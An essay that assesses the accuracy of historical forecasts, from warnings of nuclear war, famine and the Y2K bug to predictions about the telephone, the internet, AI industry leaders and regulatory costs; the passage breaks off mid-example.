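When a reporter asked President Kennedy in March 1963 whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests, he replied that he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). By 1970 five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and Israel probably had some too. India tested a device in 1974, so there were at most seven nuclear powers by 1975. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

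People who cite Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons as a failed forecast often leave out his condition, "unless we are successful". In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Kennedy's warning may therefore have helped prevent the spread it predicted. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised his successor, thought a major American effort could halt or slow the spread, and in the 1970s American pressure helped stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

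In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller (2010) says he thinks instead that few countries ever wanted weapons that cost so much and had so little military use. An earlier forecast by Kennedy partly supports this view. During the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy said that "ten, 15, or 20" countries might have a nuclear capability by the next election (Mueller, 2018, *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*). Five had tested a bomb by the 1964 election, and a treaty signed only a year earlier can't explain the difference. Kennedy's figures would probably have been too high even without diplomacy, but diplomacy probably also kept the number down.

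Most other forecasters also expected nuclear weapons to spread faster than they did, according to Brookings' *Predicting Proliferation*, and independent experts overshot by more than intelligence agencies. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries intended to build a bomb. Nearly 80% of the testable ones were right. The assessments went from very inaccurate to very accurate over that period, apparently because the analysts learned from their failures. Their task was easier than forecasting a world total 12 years ahead, because they judged one country at a time and soon found out whether they were right.

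### Predictions of certain war

In December 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that it was a "certainty" that nuclear bombs would go off "within, at the most, ten years". This forecast too was conditional: it assumed that there was no agreement on tests, that the arms race accelerated and that other countries joined in. Mueller's book mentions the arms race condition, but his 2018 article leaves it out. On a strict reading, Snow's forecast was never put to the test, because the treaty of 1963 meant that one of its conditions was not met. But the treaty did not stop the arms race. By 1970 the Soviet Union had about seven times as many warheads as in 1960 and China had joined in, yet no country had used a nuclear bomb in war since 1945.

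Hans Morgenthau, one of the founders of the academic study of international relations, is said to have proclaimed in 1979 that nuclear war was inevitable, but the original source is a former student's memory of a private remark. In *2011 Prospects for Humanity*, Boyle recalls visiting Morgenthau at home on 10 November 1979 and asking him about the future. Morgenthau, who was ill and died eight months later, answered that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war—a strategic nuclear war" and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. He said he did not expect to live to see the war but was afraid that Boyle might. Boyle died in January 2025 without seeing one, so the forecast looks bad, although Morgenthau gave no date.

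Mueller quotes another forecast that is much easier to test. In 1974 a nuclear scientist said people should expect an explosion that would "kill a lot of people" once every four or five years, which implies a risk of at least 20% a year.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk is the same every year, and what happens in one year doesn't affect the next, the chance of n years without nuclear war is

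(1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the yearly risk.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 20% | About 1 in 70 million |

The record refutes the scientist's 1974 forecast. If it had been right, the chance of getting through the 52 years since without nuclear war would have been about one in 110,000. The record also makes a risk of 5% a year hard to believe. But it is only weak evidence against 1% a year, which would have given a 56% chance of nuclear war over the past 81 years. Someone who initially found 1% and 0.1% equally plausible should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Mueller argued in 2018 that either we are "the luckiest people in history" or people have overstated the risks. This is a good reply to Snow and Morgenthau, but surviving a risk of 1% a year would not have taken unusual luck. Survival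 also can't refute a single forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe, a complaint Mueller makes about estimates of the danger from AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026).

The risk of nuclear war surely varied from year to year. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If he was anywhere near right, a large part of the danger since 1945 fell within those two weeks, and we can infer little about the next crisis from the quiet decades since. Mueller counted articles on nuclear issues in an index of American magazines and found over 400 a year in 1961–63, about 71 a year in 1972–78 and 665 in 1983. Public fear followed political tension rather than the size of the arsenals, which grew during the 1970s. He takes this as a sign that the weapons mattered little. But if crises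 make nuclear war likely, people were right to worry more when tension was high.

Near-accidents also provide some evidence about the risk of nuclear war, which a count of years without one leaves out. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters showed a mass Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after its satellites detected sunlight reflected off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve more missiles. In 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. A government engineer later concluded that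 a single switch had kept one of them from exploding.

Nina Tannenwald, who replied to Mueller in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*, thought such near misses were enough to show the danger. They show that the warning systems could fail badly, but also that people caught the failures, and nobody knows how likely each incident was to end in war. If each of twenty incidents had a 2% chance of doing so, the total risk would be about one in three, but at 0.1% each it would be only 2%. Forecasters still disagree about the risk of nuclear war. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that in a 2022 tournament known as the XPT, people with outstanding forecasting records expected more countries to get nuclear weapons than subject experts did, but thought the weapons were less likely to be used.

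Survival is even weaker evidence about a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because anyone who looks back sees a past without human extinction, however likely extinction was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Some philosophers reject the argument, saying that a man who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. The problem is small for nuclear war, since most nuclear wars would leave many survivors, and the few bombs Snow warned of would have left nearly everyone alive.

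### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but held off when other scientists objected. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. Berg and his colleagues described the danger as a "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

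Researchers complied, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the precautions inadequate because nobody can retrieve a new form of life once it is released. James Watson came to regret signing the letter and thought the restrictions pointless.

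To test this fear, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the US National Institutes of Health put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the viral DNA in the bacteria was far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes relaxed their rules over the next few years. Berg later wrote that researchers had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented harm to public health.

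The alarm therefore proved false. The feared harm did not appear even after the rules were loosened and many more laboratories took up the work, so the precautions can't explain much of its absence. But Berg's group had claimed only that the danger was possible, and had asked for a pause while people looked into it. The pause lasted about seven months for most of the experiments.

Scientists and historians returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. Many praised the voluntary pause but criticized the original meeting for not discussing biological weapons and for excluding most of the public. In 1975 the Soviet Union was expanding a secret germ-weapons programme. The good safety record comes mostly from work with weakened bacteria, so it doesn't show that all genetic engineering is safe. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding one gene to mousepox virus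 made it kill even some vaccinated mice. Participants in 2025 also discussed "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria made from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize.

### Famine and the price of metals

Paul Ehrlich's warning was much more definite than Berg's. He wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The death rate fell, and famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed perhaps a few million people during the decade, around a hundredth of the number he had predicted.

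Ehrlich also wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with India who thought the country would feed itself by 1971. India's wheat harvest rose from 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, mainly because farmers planted new high-yielding varieties and used more fertilizer and irrigation. They had begun planting the new wheat before his book came out, so the switch was not a response to his warning.

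In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to name raw materials he expected to become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought, on paper, $200 worth of each. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

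The bet is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) checked other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. Metal prices also depend on recessions and new mines, and are a very poor measure of famine. The mass starvation Ehrlich forecast did not happen, so his forecast would have failed even if he had won the bet.

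### Runaway nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler based his warning about nanomachines on an imagined machine that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be 2³⁶ copies, or about 69 billion, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they had enough raw material. People called this the "grey goo" problem. The arithmetic is correct, but the same reasoning applies to bacteria. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, and at that rate its descendants would also outweigh the Earth within two days, but they run out of food long before then.

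The fear spread after Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* in 2000 suggesting that people should give up some lines of research. In 2004 Drexler, who had first raised the warning, largely withdrew the claim that a runaway could happen by accident. He and Chris Phoenix wrote that factories would not need machines capable of copying themselves in the wild, so someone would have to design such a machine deliberately. He also told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He still believed in molecular manufacturing and worried about its use in weapons. The warning has never been tested, because no one has built a working assembler.

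### The millennium bug

The Y2K warnings concerned a fixed date, 1 January 2000, when many old programs might treat the year as 1900 because they stored only its last two digits. Governments and companies worldwide spent roughly $300 billion or more finding and fixing the fault. Edward Yardeni, a prominent Wall Street economist, put the chance of a global recession at 70%. Very little went wrong when the date arrived.

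The year 2000 computer fault did cause failures. A few days before the new year, thousands of card machines in British shops stopped working because they were checking dates ahead. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in a test for Down's syndrome. The United States lost data from some of its spy satellites for several days. Programmers had also found and repaired many serious faults in advance, so one would expect a quiet New Year's Day whether the danger had been imaginary or they had removed it.

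The best way to separate the two is to look at countries and organizations that did little to prepare. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet neither had a disaster. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that many schools and small businesses in English-speaking countries had also prepared little and had only minor trouble. If most unrepaired systems had been likely to fail seriously, these places should have had many serious failures.

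That is strong evidence that people wasted much of the money. It is weaker evidence that they wasted the rest, because the late starters often used fewer computers, many ran software that American suppliers had already fixed, and they could copy other people's repairs. A shop can write receipts by hand while its till is repaired, but a bank that has miscalculated interest on a million accounts has a much more serious problem. The predictions of general collapse were probably false alarms, while the warnings to banks and telephone companies were probably sound and helped prevent the failures they predicted. Nobody has reliably worked out how much of the spending was needed and how much was wasted.

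### Features of the failed and the sound warnings

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* argues that popular predictions of technological doom go wrong by assuming that what is possible in principle will happen soon. This is a fair criticism of Ehrlich and Snow. But the essay is mostly about predictions that failed, so it misses the opposite mistake, which Groves and the intelligence analysts made when they accepted that a Soviet bomb was possible but thought it was far away.

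The worst forecasts of catastrophe were hasty, and they share other faults. Snow, Morgenthau and Ehrlich all claimed near-certainty about events that depended on the decisions of many people. Ehrlich projected that population would keep growing while assuming that harvests could not keep up, and Drexler projected continued doubling while assuming unlimited raw material. Morgenthau thought nothing could be done, and Ehrlich thought it was too late to prevent mass starvation, so neither allowed for people responding to the danger.

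The sound warnings needed fewer assumptions about people. Franck and his colleagues assumed only that the Soviet Union would want a bomb and that its physicists were competent. Henderson assumed that drivers would go on buying leaded petrol, and Molina and Rowland that factories would go on making CFCs. Each warning concerned a specific cause of harm, came from people who worked on the subject, and relied on science that others could check. When Franck's group went beyond physics and predicted how countries would protect their cities, its forecasts were less accurate.

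The warning about recombinant DNA had nearly all of these good features, but the harm it warned of did not happen. It lacked evidence for one essential step, that altered gut bacteria could survive outside the laboratory and make people ill. These patterns come from a handful of famous cases, so they can help people examine a new warning but not calculate how likely it is to be right.

Warnings are also often right about the kind of harm but wrong about its scale. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through bombing from the air. Palladium estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, most of them with bullets and artillery shells. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilization but right about the danger of bombing, and the Blitz on London began eight years after his warning.

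## Predictions of uses, winners and losers

Like Baldwin, people who make commercial forecasts are often right that a product will arrive but wrong about who will profit from it or how it will change people's lives.

In November 1995 Bill Gates, the head of Microsoft, published a description of a "wallet PC", a pocket computer that would send messages, store hundreds of photographs, show maps and find its owner's position by satellite. After reviewing 25 forecasts from the mid-1990s, Quartz judged that almost no other prediction of the time was as accurate. The iPhone appeared 12 years later. Microsoft had foreseen this kind of device and had plenty of money and engineers, but Apple and Google took the market. In 2015 Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion, mostly on the phone business it had bought from Nokia, and Gates later called losing to Google's Android system his greatest mistake.

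To predict who will gain from a technology, a forecaster has to predict how rivals will behave as well as what engineers will build. If many firms can make the same thing, competition pushes the price down and customers get most of the benefit. A firm that controls something scarce, such as a patent or the only line between two cities, can keep more of it. Even shares in a successful company are a bad purchase if investors paid a price that only greater success would have justified.

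The social effects of a technology are even harder to predict. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of a technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. The historian Jill Lepore found the same pattern in a 1968 book of forecasts for 2018, concluding that most of the expected machines now exist but have had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?*, 2018). J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, a contributor to the book, correctly expected that sending pictures and text and operating distant computers would become almost as common as telephoning, but wrote that he could not guess what this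 would do to the world.

### The telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also contributed to the 1968 book. He foresaw researchers at computer consoles combining people's shopping, school and social security records. Pool later wrote the best-known study of early predictions about a single technology, *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). He and his students searched official documents, technical publications, speeches and marketing literature, according to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*. They collected 186 predictions from the 65 years after the telephone's invention in 1876.

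According to *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), Pool sorted the predictions about the telephone by what they claimed. Some said only that people would use it in a certain way. Others said that a certain use would change society, or that society would change once telephones were common, without naming a use. The last group contained all the other predictions.

Predictions about the telephone's service and uses held up best. In March 1878 Alexander Graham Bell wrote to British investors about running wires to houses, shops and factories, much as gas and water pipes did. A central office would connect any two customers, and further wires would join the offices of different cities. At the time, most telephones worked in pairs on private lines. Claims that the telephone would defeat crime held up badly. They came mostly from journalists and reformers, and the telephone's developers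 and policing experts made no such promise.

Pool concluded that the best forecasters had considered the engineering and the market together, which most of the people he studied did not. Bell had to consider both because he was asking investors for money. Elisha Gray, a professional telegraph inventor, knew more about electricity than Bell and filed a description of a telephone on the same day as Bell's patent application. But in 1875 Gray had written that a talking telegraph had no commercial value for the time being, because existing methods could carry more business over a line. Gray was comparing the telephone with the telegraph for sending messages between offices, while Bell was thinking about conversations between people who had never used a telegraph.

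William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, told Parliament in 1879 that Americans needed the telephone more than the British did, because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. His reasoning made economic sense, and for decades it seemed right. In 1914 the United States had nearly ten telephones for every hundred people, while Britain had fewer than two. But Preece wrongly assumed that messengers would always be cheap.

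The most famous misjudgement was made by William Orton, president of the Western Union telegraph company, who turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 in late 1876. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) says he is remembered for the worst decision in American business history. Wondermark's *True Stuff* concluded that somebody had made up the often-quoted internal memo in which Western Union dismisses the telephone as a toy, after finding no trace of its text in any document up to 1950. The memo also doesn't fit what the company did next, since within about a year it was selling telephones designed by Gray and Thomas Edison. Bell's company sued, and in 1879 Western Union left the business in return for a fifth of the rental income for 17 years, so Orton seems to have underestimated the patents more than the telephone itself.

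There are two reasons to be careful with Pool's explanation. First, Bell and his colleagues ran the company that won, so they could help make their own predictions come true. Second, a study of one successful technology leaves out people who combined engineering with market analysis and backed a technology that failed. Wise's larger comparison found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. This is consistent with Pool, who never said that engineering knowledge alone was enough to forecast well. But Wise didn't test the combination of skills that Pool recommended, so Pool's explanation remains plausible but rests on one case.

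### The internet in the 1990s

In 2001 the director of Pew's internet project asked Elon University in North Carolina to repeat Pool's work for the internet. The work began in 2003, when a class there looked for statements from 400 experts. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* now holds more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. The compilers looked for people who had "something important to say", so it is a rich archive but a poor sample of ordinary opinion. It doesn't show what share of the predictions came true. In an earlier study of 244 predictions from newspapers, magazines and one book, Book and Frontani decided not to mark them right or wrong, because most were too vague to measure. Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020) compares experts' forecasts with events, but only for eight trends chosen after the outcomes were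 known.

Individual claims from the archive can still be graded, and the results depend heavily on what kind of claim they were.

| Kind | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Vinton Cerf, 1994: 300 million users by the end of the decade | Close; about 361 million in 2000 |
| Adoption | Nicholas Negroponte, mid-1990s: a billion users by 2000 | Nearly three times too high; true by about 2005 |
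| Use | Negroponte: people will buy books and newspapers over the internet | Right |
| Use | Clifford Stoll, 1995: no online database will replace the daily newspaper | Wrong for most readers |
| Social effect | *Time*'s economists: it will transform nearly everything, "mostly for good" | Right about the change; people still dispute the rest |
| Social effect | Statement put to experts in 2004: bigger social networks will increase trust by 2014 | No rise in trust among Americans |

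In 1992, Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic rules, predicted 100 million American users and "tens of millions more" abroad. The American figure was about right, but he raised his total within two years because the rest of the world was joining so quickly. Negroponte, who ran MIT's Media Lab, called his figure of a billion a guess. He was much better at predicting what people would do online than how soon they would do it.

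Stoll, an astronomer famous for catching a hacker, had been online for two decades when *Newsweek* published his article "The Internet? Bah!" in February 1995. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints it under the headline claim that the internet will fail, but in his subtitle Stoll claimed only that cyberspace would never be "nirvana". He wrote that online shopping lacked a safe way to pay and, above all, salespeople. He also described searching for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and spending 15 minutes sorting through a schoolchild's essay, a broken game and a picture of a monument. These complaints were accurate in 1995, but a better search engine could solve the Trafalgar problem, and Google provided one within a few years. Amazon opened its online shop five months after the article.

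The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, 'Newsweek' takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017) reports that *Newsweek* marked corrections on Stoll's column. Stoll had already admitted that of all his mistakes, "few have been as public as my 1995 howler". Quartz calls each of his main claims wrong, which is too harsh. One was that no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher, and none has. About five-sixths of American retail spending still happens offline. He was also right that people would struggle to tell good information from bad online and that electronic contact would often be a poor substitute for company. He predicted the internet's social effects better than many enthusiasts did, though he was bad at predicting how people would use it.

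The 2004 statement about trust shows the same split. Pew put it to a group of experts that included many internet pioneers. Many of the experts agreed that the internet would enlarge people's social networks but doubted that this would make them trust one another more. They were right on both points. In 2014, about three in ten Americans said that most people can be trusted, a share no higher than a decade earlier.

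Bob Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, made a more precise mistake in December 1995. He predicted in the magazine *InfoWorld* that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", and promised to eat the column if it did not. He kept the promise at a conference in California on 10 April 1997, according to Reuters' *Sage who warned of Net's collapse eats his words* (1997). In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) told network engineers that he had eaten all of it.

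His message to the engineers only partly retracted his prediction. He wrote that he had been wrong about a "gigalapse" in 1996, meaning an outage in which users lost a billion hours of service, but also that "we were lucky" and that he stood by his story. The worst failure of 1996 cut off about six million America Online customers for 19 hours, less than an eighth of a gigalapse. Less than two weeks after his message, a faulty router at one small provider disrupted traffic across much of the internet, so the weakness he worried about was real. But he later told the South China Morning Post that he had predicted the internet would "slow down and break down occasionally", which is a far safer forecast than his original one.

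Two engineers explained what Metcalfe had missed, in replies preserved by NANOG (1997), an association of network operators. Paul Vixie pointed to the feedback between demand and capacity, and Michael Dillon pointed to the constant contact between engineers, researchers and equipment makers. When traffic grew, operators bought more equipment. They would have done so without Metcalfe's column, so his warning wasn't self-defeating.

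### The 900,000 mobile phones

A popular story about bad market forecasts is that the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in the early 1980s to expect only 900,000 mobile phones by 2000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* dates the forecast to 1980 and applies it to the United States, which had 109 million subscribers in 2000. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* applies the same number to the whole world, as *The Economist* did in 1999. Neither includes the original report. The usual claim that AT&T left the market because of the forecast is also doubtful, because the court-ordered breakup of the company in 1984 gave its mobile licences to the new regional telephone companies. McKinsey may well have made a forecast like this, but nobody should judge its accuracy without knowing whether it covered the United States or the whole world.

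Better evidence comes from forecasts that the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, collected from the trade press of 1991 and 1992. One firm expected 1.9 million European subscribers to GSM, the new digital standard, by 1995. There were more than 7 million by the middle of that year. Three forecasts for all European mobile subscribers in 2000 ranged from 11.5 to 20 million. The actual number was over 200 million, more than ten times the highest forecast. These forecasters were professionals looking less than ten years ahead at a product already on sale.

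In 2000 European phone companies paid governments more than €100 billion for licences to offer mobile internet. They were right that customers would want it, but it took most of a decade to become popular, and the companies had paid so much that several had to sell assets to reduce their debts.

### Railway and dot-com investors

British investors had already made that mistake on a much larger scale during the Railway Mania of the 1840s. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimates that, relative to the size of the economy, they spent the equivalent of $4 to $5 trillion in the United States today. In 1847 about twice as many men were building railways as were serving in the British Army. Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters all bought railway shares. Share prices fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

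The promoters were right that the public wanted railways. They were wrong about what each new mile would earn and cost. In 1844 Britain had 2,240 miles of line, which had cost about £35,700 a mile and brought in £3,280 a mile each year. If running the trains took 40% of that revenue, the owners earned

(0.6 × £3,280) / £35,700 = 5.5% a year

By 1850 there were about 6,000 miles of line. Many of the new lines served smaller places or competed with existing routes, and revenue per mile was about a third lower. At the same building cost, the return falls to 3.7%, not much more than a safe government bond paid. Passengers and factories still got their railways, and often a choice of routes. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that investors could have foreseen the low returns, because reliable figures at the time showed that demand would be too low.

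But the investors of the 1840s also had an encouraging precedent. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, found that the railway boom of the 1830s made money for its investors, even though it had the signs of a typical bubble. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, recounts that promoters proposed trains driven by sails and by rockets, and that the *Edinburgh Review* complained that several companies were planning the same routes. Sceptics who dismissed railway shares in 1836 missed a good investment, but anyone who bought them in 1845 because of that earlier success would probably have lost a great deal. The technology was the same, but by 1845 the best routes already had lines.

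During the internet boom of the late 1990s, executives at UUNET, a large network company owned by WorldCom, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. That rate would multiply traffic by about 300,000 in five years. Traffic was actually doubling roughly every year, which would multiply it by 32 over the same period. Companies laid fibre-optic cable to meet the growth UUNET claimed, and much of it sat unused for years. WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, went bankrupt in 2002. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

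Many of the failed companies had good ideas. Pets.com closed in November 2000, nine months after it first sold shares to the public, but Chewy, founded in 2011, now sells more than $10 billion of pet supplies a year. Even investors who chose a company that survived could wait a long time for its share price to recover. Cisco, which makes equipment for directing internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its annual sales have since tripled, but its share price did not pass its old peak until December 2025. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%, but investors who kept them long enough made large gains.

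### Who would lead in AI

In December 2022, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gmail's creator Paul Buchheit wrote that Google might be "a year or two away from total disruption", because AI would replace the pages of search results where Google sold advertisements. Google's search revenue rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. AI did change search, as Buchheit expected, but Google made much of the change itself. By late 2026 it was one of the three companies with the strongest public models, along with OpenAI and Anthropic.

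In a memo leaked in May 2023, Google engineer Luke Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage over competitors. He expected free, modifiable models to overtake both companies. Hobbyists were already adapting Meta's model, and he named Meta as the one clear winner. That has not happened. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's closed model at 65 on its index of general ability and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44, though Meta also has a stronger version. Sernau was more accurate about how small the lead would be. The best models with freely available weights, the numbers that make a model work, are only some months behind, but they come from well-funded Chinese companies rather than the hobbyists he had in mind.

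Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was more accurate about countries than about companies. He told *Nikkei* in April 2023 that three organizations were at the very front: OpenAI with Microsoft, Google, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He added that the gap between leaders and followers was almost always a matter of months. Judged by released models, China is still months behind, but the Beijing academy is no longer among the leading Chinese developers. Moonshot, which had just been founded when Smith spoke, made the top open-weight model of early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Smith also left out Anthropic. In June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", published in *Foreign Affairs*, that Americans overestimated Chinese AI and that US regulation would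 not give China the lead. China has not taken the lead, though it has come closer than the article's title suggests.

Three partners at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made the best early judgement about profits. They wrote in January 2023 that the companies supplying computing power, above all the chipmaker Nvidia, were probably the biggest winners so far, and that they could see no lasting advantage for companies making models or applications. This was more a description than a forecast, but it has held up well. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had made a net profit of $65.3 billion in a single quarter, while The Next Web put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion. Suppliers tend to get paid early in a boom. The firms that built Britain's railways also earned money before shareholders knew what the lines would bring in.

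In the spring of 2023, while it was trying to raise billions of dollars, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic is now one of those companies. It is too early to judge the forecast, which depends on models that nobody has trained yet, but so far Anthropic's closest rivals have stayed within months of it.

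## Predictions about what regulation would do

How long the leading AI companies stay ahead also depends on what governments require of them, and people make confident forecasts about the effects of those requirements. Opponents of a proposed rule usually claim that it will cost too much or stop innovation, while supporters claim that harm will follow without it. Cost forecasts are the easiest to check, because someone can add up what companies eventually spend.

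### Forecast and actual costs

US agencies have had to estimate the costs of major rules in advance since 1981, but they seldom check those estimates afterward. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) found 28 rules with both an agency forecast and a later study to compare it with. Most came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. A forecast counted as accurate if it was within about 25% of the actual cost. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three. The other 11 forecasts were about right or impossible to judge.

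The agencies did better at forecasting unit cost, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution. For EPA and OSHA rules, they overestimated unit cost about as often as they underestimated it. Total cost is unit cost multiplied by the amount of pollution removed, so a forecast of total cost can be too high because a rule achieved less than planned. The working paper *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes OSHA's 1976 limit on fumes from coke ovens, which make fuel for steelworks. OSHA's consultant expected three steel companies to spend $91 million. They spent $5 to $7 million, largely because they did not fully comply, and workers got less protection than OSHA had promised.

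In other cases businesses found a cheaper way to comply. OSHA's consultant expected a 1974 limit on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, to cost $1 billion. The industry spent about a quarter of that, partly because a new process for removing the gas went on sale within a year. When regulators limited the amount of a toxic chemical in beef, they expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers took simple precautions and had to destroy only three.

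Incentives also push estimates of regulatory costs upward. Regulators get much of their information from the companies they regulate, which have an obvious reason to exaggerate. In 1994 carmakers said California's standard for low-emission vehicles would add $788 to the cost of a car, while the state regulator said $114. The regulator's own survey in 1998 put the actual figure at $83. But Harrington and colleagues point out that a company can overestimate honestly, because it has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to meet a rule that may never take effect. Companies also complain when an agency's forecast is too low, but hardly anyone complains when it is too high. Agencies sometimes choose a high figure deliberately so that the rule will survive a court challenge.

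The most famous overestimate of a regulation's cost, for the American programme to reduce acid rain, is smaller than people often claim. The economist Dallas Burtraw thought the right comparison was between a forecast price of $250 for a permit to emit a ton of sulphur dioxide and an actual price of about $125. The larger gap comes from comparing industry forecasts of up to $1,500 for each ton removed with the permit price of about $150 in the late 1990s. Regulators have also greatly underestimated some costs. In 1988 the EPA estimated that banning the pesticide aldicarb would cost $135 million in total. The substitutes failed to protect potatoes from a virus, and that alone may have cost growers more than $100 million. The EPA let farmers in some places use aldicarb again.

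Other reviews also found more overestimates than underestimates, but the size of the gap varies a lot. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarizes several of them, including a 2005 review by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and a 1997 study by Hart Hodges of forecasts by industry.

| Review | Whose forecasts | Rules compared | Too high | Too low | About right or unclear |
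|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodges, 1997 | Industry | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | Regulators, mostly American | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| OMB, 2005 | US regulators | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 | UK regulators | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, also showed that even unbiased forecasts can be too high most of the time. Suppose a certain type of rule costs $80 million nine times in ten and $280 million once in ten, when something goes badly wrong. The average is

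0.9 × $80 million + 0.1 × $280 million = $100 million

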